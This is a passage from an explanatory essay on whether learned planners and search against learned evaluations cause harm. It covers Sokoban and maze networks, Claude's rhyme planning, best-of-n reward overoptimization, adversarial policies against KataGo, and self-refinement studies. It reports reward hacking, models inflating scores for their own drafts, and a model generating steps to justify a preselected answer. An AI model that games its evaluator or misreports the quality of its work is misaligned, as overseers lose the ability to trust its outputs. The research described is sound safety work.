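In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections that produce the suppression left both routes active. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels that hold the plan had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

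They also used this knowledge to improve the network. It had learned on 10-by-10 boards, but when they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level. This is hard to explain if the network had only memorized familiar layouts.

### Does this count as a search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not search as they defined it. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and they found no mechanism for comparing plans. The network also did not take longer to solve the levels on which A\*, a standard search program, had to examine more positions.

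The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, instead calls the DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning an AI that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. It finds a learned value in how strong the activity is along each route. The earlier probe may have failed because it tested for the value in another form. Failing to find a search is therefore weak evidence that a network has none, especially when researchers don't know what form it would take.

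On the newer account, the network has all four parts of a search. It represents future moves and competing routes, gives each route a strength, and chooses the stronger one. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the choice as approximating an argmax. This is evidence against any claim that agents trained without a search program only follow habits.

But the network compares very few plans. It builds a few routes outwards from the boxes and targets and resolves conflicts between them. An argmax over all possible plans would cover about 10¹⁸ action sequences for a typical level in the training set, which takes 30 steps with four possible actions at each step.

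The learned value also differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, so a longer route should score lower, but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer route.

Shah could cite this as a case in which training gave the network a slightly wrong standard, with an error that goes unnoticed in ordinary levels. Turner could reply that the network has a flawed standard but doesn't search for situations that exploit the flaw. Both would be right, but the network can only push boxes and can't think about its own evaluations, so we can't infer much from its behavior about what a reflective agent with the same flaw would do.

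The DRC's design may also make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn, because the network's activity is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Several goals in a maze

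Turner helped study what goal a network pursues, which matters more to his argument than how it finds a route. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. During training, heading for the cheese therefore led to much the same place as heading for the top-right corner, as with the coin and the corner in CoinRun.

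When the cheese is elsewhere, the two aims lead the mouse to different places. Mini and colleagues found that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse to other places in the maze by editing the activity in those channels.

Turner's side rightly cites this result as evidence that learned values depend on context. It also supports Shah, because every reward in training was correct and the network still learned to pursue the corner. The result is less informative about planning. One edit can give the network a new destination, so its ability to navigate must be partly separate from its goal, as Ruthenis's idea of a general-purpose search would suggest. But that ability could consist of learned habits, and the redirection doesn't show that the network compares or scores routes.

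### Rhymes and reasoning in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by tracing how internal features influence one another and the output. In one example, the model had to write a line that rhymes with "grab it", which is easier to do well if it chooses the last word in advance. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the model was already representing rhyming words, including "rabbit", at the line break before it wrote the new line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

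So the model had stored a future word, with at least one alternative available, and used it to shape the words before it. The example doesn't show that the model scored several complete lines and picked the best. It may have settled on a likely last word and then written towards it.

A commenter under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, connected the rhyme with a mathematical example in which the model selected the result of a calculation first and then generated steps that led to it. The comparison shows that planning ahead can serve a bad purpose, such as producing a false justification, without any large search.

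Other language models give weaker evidence. A model doesn't have to plan in order to rhyme, since it can look back at "grab it" when it reaches the end of the next line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but when Ma and Rui replaced the activity there, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on it.

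This largely negative result shows why a successful probe isn't enough to show planning, but it doesn't rule out planning elsewhere in the network. Ma and Rui cite steering experiments, which change a model's activity in a chosen direction. In these experiments, most open models of up to 30 billion parameters stored their plans at the last word of a line instead. The probes worked better on larger models in all three families, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also links this kind of planning to model size, so tests on small models may understate how much the leading ones plan.

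In models that reason at length, some researchers have found signs of the coming reasoning in the model's activity before it writes the first word. The written reasoning could therefore just repeat a decision already made. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how far ahead this internal planning reaches. They consider it unlikely that a model computes its whole course of reasoning in advance. If they are right, a long comparison of plans would have to run partly through the written text, and people could read some of it even if the model left out the reason for its choice.

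## What happens when a system searches harder against its own learned evaluations?

The Sokoban networks compare only a few routes, so we can't learn from them what a wide search would do to an agent with flawed values. Other AI systems do search widely for outputs with high learned scores, and researchers can test whether widening the search improves the results. This requires an *outside score*, a measure of quality that the system doesn't control, such as human ratings or checked answers. The argument for catastrophe implies that a wide enough search will eventually make the outside score fall. Turner expects the same of any system that takes the argmax over a very large set of options, so cases where more search keeps raising the outside score are some evidence against both views.

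### The best translation is no translation

A translation network writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, including a marker that ends the sentence. A translation's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Most systems therefore use *beam search*, which keeps only the few most probable unfinished translations at each step.

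Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search for the exact translation that a model scores highest. Adding a token always lowers the score, so their program can abandon an unfinished translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 sentences from English into German and measured quality by BLEU, which counts the phrases a translation shares with a human one.

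| Search | BLEU | Missed the top-scored translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the network gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find these. A larger network scored the empty translation highest for 25.8 percent of sentences.

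Scores built this way favor short sentences. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the network gives each a probability of 0.7. The product is about 0.0008, so the empty translation scores higher if the network gives even a 0.1 percent chance to ending the sentence immediately. That error is too small to matter when the program follows the network's most probable suggestions. The same network supplies both the suggestions and the score, so the experiment supports Turner's claim that an argmax can find outputs that a system's learned habits would hardly ever produce.

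But an exact search over a vast number of translations did no harm once it could no longer exploit the error about length. Stahlberg and Byrne also made the exact search produce translations as long as beam search's. On the roughly half of the sentences they tested this way, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. When they set the length to that of the human translation instead, the exact search scored 37.9.

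Searching harder can lower quality even when the search isn't exact. In a test described in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, translation quality peaked when beam search kept 10 candidates, and keeping more led to translations that were too short.

### Looking further ahead and playing worse

In the 1980s, Dana Nau and other researchers studied artificial games in which looking further ahead made a program play worse. Nau called this *game-tree pathology*. Suppose a program mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, in 10 percent of positions, and its errors are independent. It faces a lost position with ten possible moves, each of which has ten possible replies. If it judges the position directly, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it instead judges the positions after every move and reply, the result depends on how many replies win for the opponent:

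- With one winning reply to each move, the program wrongly thinks it has a winning move about 33 percent of the time.
- With three winning replies to each move, it makes this mistake about 0.5 percent of the time, because it would have to misjudge all three.

Real games are usually more like the second case, since a player in a good position tends to have several good continuations. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that the problem was worst when there are many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. It wasn't widespread in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

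Errors in the world model can have a similar effect. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program for Pokémon battles that ranked 33rd in the world. For each extra turn it looks ahead, the program has to guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's team and the outcome of random events. These guesses build on each other, so looking many turns ahead predicts a future that won't happen. The program still needed to look ahead, so the developers had to find the number of turns that worked best.

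### Overrated actions in Q-learning

In *Q-learning*, an agent learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. After an action, it moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a),

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, Q(s′, a) is its present estimate for taking action a there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum over the actions brings in the optimizer's curse.

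For example, an agent can take 1 point now or enter a room with ten buttons that are all worth nothing. Its estimates of the buttons' values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so if the agent doesn't discount future points, it learns to value the room at about 1.54 points and gives up the certain point. It also starts to overrate every action that leads towards the room.

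The fix is to keep two sets of estimates with independent errors. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the agent uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate its value. In the example, the second set's error on the chosen button is as likely to be negative as positive, so the room's estimated value averages 0 and the agent takes the point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that overestimation also occurs in large networks. DQN, a program that had reached human level on many Atari games, substantially overestimated the value of its actions in some of those games. The paper's fix, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose an action and an older copy to value it. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so the fix is only partial, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still describes it that way.

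An agent that can try the overrated action has another protection. If it enters the room and keeps pressing the button it rates highest, it gets nothing, and its estimate falls. The agent loses some points and learns more slowly, but the error doesn't have to be permanent.

### Tricks that work only in a simulator

An agent that practices in a learned simulator doesn't get this correction. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens in a video game where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They used the networks as a simulator and trained a small controller to survive in it. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting in some games and made their fireballs disappear in others.

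Neither trick works in the real game. In a later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber reported that a controller trained in one version of the simulator usually got the perfect score of 2,100 there but did worse than random play in the real game. They explained that such a controller usually visits situations unlike those in the simulator's training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

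The controller learned the trick as a habit during training and doesn't search for it while playing. Training might teach an actor to paint diamonds blue in the same way.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers of language models often use a method called *best-of-n*. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the outside score and called it the gold model. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then selected answers by a small model's score and checked them with the gold model. The gold score first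 rose and later fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where R is the gain in gold score over an unselected answer, and d measures how far selection shifts the answers away from the model's usual ones. α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

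If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the gain peaks at about 150 answers. At 60,000 answers, a third of that gain is lost, and at about 24 million, selection is no better than picking at random. Beyond that, the formula predicts results that are worse than random and keep getting worse without limit. This matches the direction of change in the argument for catastrophe, but the decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n.

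Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors couldn't have produced the fall. They suspect that strong selection finds answers unlike those the small reward models learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores held up better under selection.

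Gao and colleagues found that a more capable language model didn't exploit the reward model more. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of selection, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone creates the danger, but they tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

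### How common is the fall?

Gao's curve is only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied which of these occur in practice, using answers that can be checked, such as computer programs and solutions to mathematics problems.

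They first showed that best-of-n depends on the reward model only through its ranking of the answers. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest-scored to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest-ranked answers. At n = 64, almost half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent. V can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked answers are worse on average than lower-ranked ones. A reward model that ranks most answers well can therefore still fail under strong selection.

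In public data covering five tasks, with 32 answers to each question, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all of them in writing code. They also generated 256 answers to each of many mathematics questions and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, no test showed a clear fall in accuracy as the number of answers grew. When one reward model received only the answers to a set of harder problems, accuracy peaked at 4 answers per question and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256.

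These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but they can't rule out a fall in quality in wider searches. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of answers can show that quality will keep rising when a search covers more answers than the set contains.

How much selection is worthwhile depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with

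√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used in training and K is Gao's d squared. In other words, more selection helps until K reaches about log M, and then the limit is what the reward model knows. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 22 percent. Developers could use the rule to decide when to stop, but they can't collect comparisons for plans nobody has thought of.

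*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high. Sampling by softmax instead of always taking the top score helped a little, but no single amount of randomness was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

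Other remedies reduce the reward model's influence where it is least reliable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes best-of-n's decline to scoring errors among the rare, highly scored answers, and examines whether a better selection rule could keep improving as it considers more answers. In the tests reported in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a pessimistic rule kept improving, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse. Like Smith and Winkler's correction, pessimism works if the system can identify which of its scores are unreliable.

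### Why more search helps in Go

Go programs also search against a learned evaluation, and they get much stronger as they search more. Several features of the game and the method keep the search from settling on moves that the evaluation mistakenly rates highly.

1. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can't plan around something that only a faulty simulator would allow. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules also settle who has won.
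2. The program evaluates new positions as it looks further ahead. If it overrates a position, it will explore what follows, and the later evaluations can expose the mistake. It also considers the opponent's best replies, which are often the ones that refute a bad move.
3. It averages the evaluations along each line. If one position in 100 looks 50 percentage points better than it is and the rest are accurate, the average is off by only half a point. A program that took the highest of the 100 could be off by the full 50.
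4. It learns from games it has played using search. If the search keeps steering into an overrated position and losing, those losses become training data, and the network learns to rate the position lower.

The fourth feature corrects only errors that come up in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for errors that training had not exposed. They trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own search, and its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

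The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in every game in which KataGo didn't search. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

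KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also hardened a version of KataGo themselves, over nine rounds of attack and defense. The table shows how often the attackers won at different numbers of search steps per move. Sixty-four steps are enough to make KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents.

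| Version of KataGo | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, not trained against the attack | 97% | Not given | 72% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | Not given |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | Not given |
| Hardened over nine rounds | 59% | 42% | Not given |

More search made every version harder to beat, so it didn't amplify the error in KataGo's evaluation. But it corrected the error slowly. Tseng and colleagues found that extra search helped much less against the strongest attackers than it would against an ordinary opponent. The second feature explains why, because if the network also misjudges most of the positions that follow, the search doesn't reveal the mistake until it reaches the capture. Other weaknesses were easier to correct. One attacker beat the hardened version in 81 percent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 percent at 4,096.

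Both sides of the dispute can use these results. KataGo had not exploited this flaw in years of search and self-play, and an outside opponent had to expose it. Turner would expect this of an agent with no motive to fool itself. But KataGo fell into the trap because it chose moves that its own evaluation rated highly. If the real world sometimes presents such traps without an opponent, an agent that plans this way can fall into them too.

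### What separates the two groups

Whether more search makes a system worse seems to depend on whether anything can expose a wrong score before the system acts on it. The amount of search doesn't explain which systems got worse. KataGo used ten million steps for a single move and still benefited, while translations got worse when beam search kept more than ten candidates.

| System | Error that the search exploits | What can expose it |
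|---|---|---|
| Translation | Short sentences score too high | Nothing in the search |
| Learned simulator | Wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations | Only a test in the real game |
| Best-of-n | Unusual answers score too high | Nothing, unless someone checks the answer |
| Q-learning | Chance errors in the estimates | A second set of estimates, or trying the action |
| Go | Some positions look too good | Later positions and the final result |

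The effect of a wider search also depends on whether the errors consistently favor one kind of output. Shortening a translation raised its score almost every time, so a wider search led steadily towards the empty sentence. Errors without such a pattern mostly add noise, and a wider search can still find better options despite them.

An AI planning in the real world would have only some of Go's protections. If it buys a second diamond press, it can count the diamonds and correct its estimate. But its world model isn't exact, and it can't practice a plan such as building the first city on Mars. More search is most likely to hurt on new, irreversible plans like this. A reflective agent might notice the risk and test such plans in small steps. The systems described here don't show whether an agent would do this, because none of them could decide how to search.

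None of the exploited outputs in these experiments was dangerous. The searches returned empty sentences, bad answers and controllers that failed at a video game. The experiments show that strong search can ruin the results, but not that the ruined results would tend to give an AI power over people.

The danger also depends on what the flawed evaluator is used for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that an AI with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because an opponent could exploit it, but that flaws are a bigger worry in a system that trains or checks another AI.

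## What happens when a language model revises its work by its own judgment?

Best-of-n relies on a separate reward model, but in *self-refinement* a single language model writes a text, criticizes it, often scores it, and rewrites it, while its weights stay the same. This process resembles the loop in Turner's pseudocode. After each round, researchers can check whether the model's score still agrees with an outside score.

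### Drafting, criticizing and rewriting

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the basic loop:

1. The model receives a task and writes a first answer.
2. It receives the task and its answer, with a request for feedback. Examples in the request show it how to point to a specific problem and suggest a specific change.
3. It receives the task again with all its earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new answer.
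4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback calls for no more changes or it has done four rounds.

For example, the model writes a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, the model writes that this is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result. It then uses the formula in its next version.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. On the task of writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. GPT-4's revised conversational replies beat its first replies in 74.6 percent of comparisons. But the study partly relied on GPT-4 in place of human judges, and GPT-4's preferences are not an independent measure of its own writing.

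The loop hardly helped with mathematics, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The models couldn't identify which solutions were wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also questioned some of the other gains. They noticed that the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original request. When they put the fuller description into the original request for the sentence task, the first answer scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1. So part of the reported gain came from telling the model more clearly what to do.

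### When a second look makes answers worse

Huang and colleagues also asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review.

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Accuracy can't fall under that rule, because the model never revises a correct answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday questions rose to 89.7 percent this way.

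Simple arithmetic explains why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. Suppose it answers a share p of questions correctly, and that a review fixes a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

When accuracy before review (p) is 95.5 percent, a review that changes more than 4.7 percent of the right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy, even if it corrects every answer that was originally wrong.

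Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks and found that reviewing their own answers improved the models' average results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle that requires finding values that make a long formula true. Its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The table shows how two models' answers changed, as a percentage of all questions.

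| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzle | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.75 | 13.25 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

In one reasoning benchmark, the gain was larger on the types of problems whose answers were easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time, and its average score fell.

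Open-ended work is harder to improve this way. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models had up to five attempts to revise their answers. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5 to 31.3 percent and GPT-5's from 27.5 to 29.1 percent. On average, models stopped revising after three or four attempts, although most of their answers still failed.

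The models could make the corrections once they knew what to correct. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist, it reached 75.8 percent. When they told Claude Opus 4.1 which items it had missed, it rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent. This is partly because the feedback gave away the marking scheme, but it shows that the models were worse at judging their own work than at improving it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) claims that the quality of the evaluator determines exactly how far any self-improvement loop can go. The results fit this claim, though a loop can also lower performance, as it did for GPT-4 in mathematics.

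Reasoning models can check their work well and still gain little from a second look, because they often do the checking before they give their first answer. In Lee and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens after its first attempt and mostly confirmed what it had already written. None of these studies covers the flagship models released since the summer of 2026, so their results may understate what the best systems can now do.

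### Essays that impress their own judge

A revision that fails to improve the work is reward hacking only if the model also gives it a higher score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for this in the editing of college application essays.

The experiment started with 23 essays written by people. One copy of a language model, the judge, commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy, the author, used the comments and scores to rewrite the essay. Both had the same written criteria, and neither was told that the other was a language model. The process ran for five rounds, and each rewrite replaced the previous draft, whatever its score.

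Pan and colleagues ran this with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, and compared three ratings of each draft:

- The *online judge* was the copy that took part in the editing and could see earlier drafts and comments.
- The *offline judge* was the same model, but it saw only one essay and had no influence on the editing.
- The human ratings came from 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each draft by the same criteria, and none saw two drafts from the same run.

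With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the online judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the online judge's scores stayed high. The offline judge, which saw the essays without the conversation, stayed close to the human ratings, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well under that condition.

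Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. The gap between the judge's scores and people's scores was clear when both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. It is strange that a judge that saw three rounds clearly inflated its scores only when the author had also seen three. But each combination had only 23 runs, so the test could have missed a moderate gap.

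GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people's ratings of its later drafts rose. With GPT-3.5, people and the online judge agreed on steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human ratings stopped rising after one round or eventually fell.

Pan and colleagues published a sample run in which a language model revises an essay about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. The judge's scores on five criteria averaged 5.8 for the original, and its comments recommended more reflection on leadership in general. After two rewrites, the essay included the phrase "howled relentlessly" to describe the wind and ended with two new sentences about trust and inspiration. The average rose to 8.6, with positive comments on the deeper reflection. The next draft was identical, but its average was 8.0, and the comments again recommended more reflection.

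*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) found a similar rise and fall in advice for rice growers. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds of refinement, then fell to 2.64 after ten. Language models acting as judges gave 4.78 to the first version, 6.21 at the peak and 5.18 at the end, so they still rated the last version above the first, whereas the scientists rated it below. Because the models' scores also fell after the peak, a rule to stop revising when the score drops would have helped in this case.

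### A translation that stays wrong

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models revise translations, sentences and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds. Like Turner's pseudocode, their loop kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the current one. They defined *self-bias* as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over many outputs.

One example in the paper is a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation was about four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. The table shows the translation through two revisions. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error lowers the score by 1 point and each major error by 5. In the last column, GPT-4 revised the same first translation using feedback from another program that had access to a correct translation.

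| Version | GPT-4's score for itself | Human score | Self-bias | Human score with outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 | 0 | −11 |
| First revision | −10 | −12 | 2 | −2 |
| Second revision | 0 | −11 | 11 | −1 |

Without outside feedback, GPT-4 changed "rats without diabetes" to "healthy rats" and then to "non-diabetic rats". It never corrected the animal, its age or the order of events, yet it eventually gave its translation a perfect score. The outside program marked where the errors were and how serious they were, but didn't show how to correct them. GPT-4 could therefore translate most of the sentence correctly once its errors were marked.

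The average results were similar to this example. In a sample of Yoruba translations that one person scored, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, on a scale with a range of 25. The translations did not measurably improve in accuracy. By an automatic measure, they became more fluent and easier to understand, though the instructions had not asked for this. Among three sizes of the open model LLaMA 2, self-bias leveled off after the fifth round in the largest and kept growing in the two smaller ones.

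Human feedback can also guide revision. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), 100 participants rated answers that a language model had revised using experts' critiques. The revised answers averaged 7.33 out of 10, compared with 6.87 for the original answers.

### Do models favor their own writing?

A model may overrate its drafts because it prefers text like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. When comparing two summaries side by side, the models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summary in 73.5 percent of such pairs.

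Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. The better a model recognized them, the more it preferred them. The researchers also labeled summaries with model names and swapped the labels. With one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but with the other set, the swap made no clear difference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that when researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences followed that identity and not the real one.

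The judge wasn't told who had written the essays, so names can't explain the inflated scores, but style might. Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase another system's translations in their own words. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations but overrated the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases were less accurate.

It isn't clear that more capable models are less biased. Pan et al. and Xu et al. found less inflation in stronger or larger models. But *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked only at cases where a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, and found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own. These findings are compatible. In an invented example, a weak model is wrong 40 percent of the time and keeps half its wrong answers, while a strong one is wrong 10 percent of the time and keeps 80 percent of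 them. The weak model keeps 20 wrong answers in every 100 and the strong one only 8, but the strong one's errors are harder to correct by self-review. The same study found that long reasoning before judging reduces this bias.

### Why do the scores inflate?

Pan and colleagues call their result reward hacking because the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings. This definition doesn't require the model writing the text to aim for a high score. The divergence has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for Turner's argument.

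When it revises, the language model may be searching for whatever its own judgment will rate highly, much as evaluation-child studies his model of his mother to find plans it overrates. That would count against Turner's argument, because nobody trained or asked the language model to exploit its own judgment.

Or the author and the judge may share a blind spot. If the network treats ornate phrases as a sign of good writing, the author will add them and the judge will reward them, though neither is trying to fool anyone. Pan and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. The diamond AI that can't tell silicon carbide from diamond is a similar case.

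The third possibility is that the loop selects noise. If it keeps whichever version scores highest, the optimizer's curse raises the self-score even if the quality never changes. With independent, normally distributed scoring errors, the best of eleven scores is on average 1.59 standard deviations too high. Xu and colleagues' loop compares up to eleven versions in ten rounds, so a standard deviation of about 4 points would account for the whole growth in GPT-4's self-bias. A single major translation error lowers the score by more than that. Similar versions probably have similar scoring errors, in which case noise would explain less. Selecting noise also can't explain the 8 points by which GPT-4 overrated its first translations, because the loop hadn't selected anything yet.

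The online judge's inflated essay scores depended on the conversation. Selection can't explain them, because Pan and colleagues kept every rewrite. A fixed blind spot doesn't fully explain them either, because the offline judge was the same network with the same preferences, and its scores mostly matched the human ones.

The online judge may be giving credit for following its advice. It had recommended reflection on leadership, and it raised the score when the essay gained two sentences on the subject, which a new reader would find bland. If so, a judge with a long history should inflate its scores regardless of how much of the history the author has seen, but Pan and colleagues found no significant sign of that. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way.

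A further experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could plant an error in the judge that the author doesn't share, such as two extra points for any essay that mentions the sea. The comments would never refer to this error, so the author could discover it only from the scores. The table shows the result each explanation predicts.

| Test | Selected noise | Shared blind spot | Search for a high score |
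|---|---|---|---|
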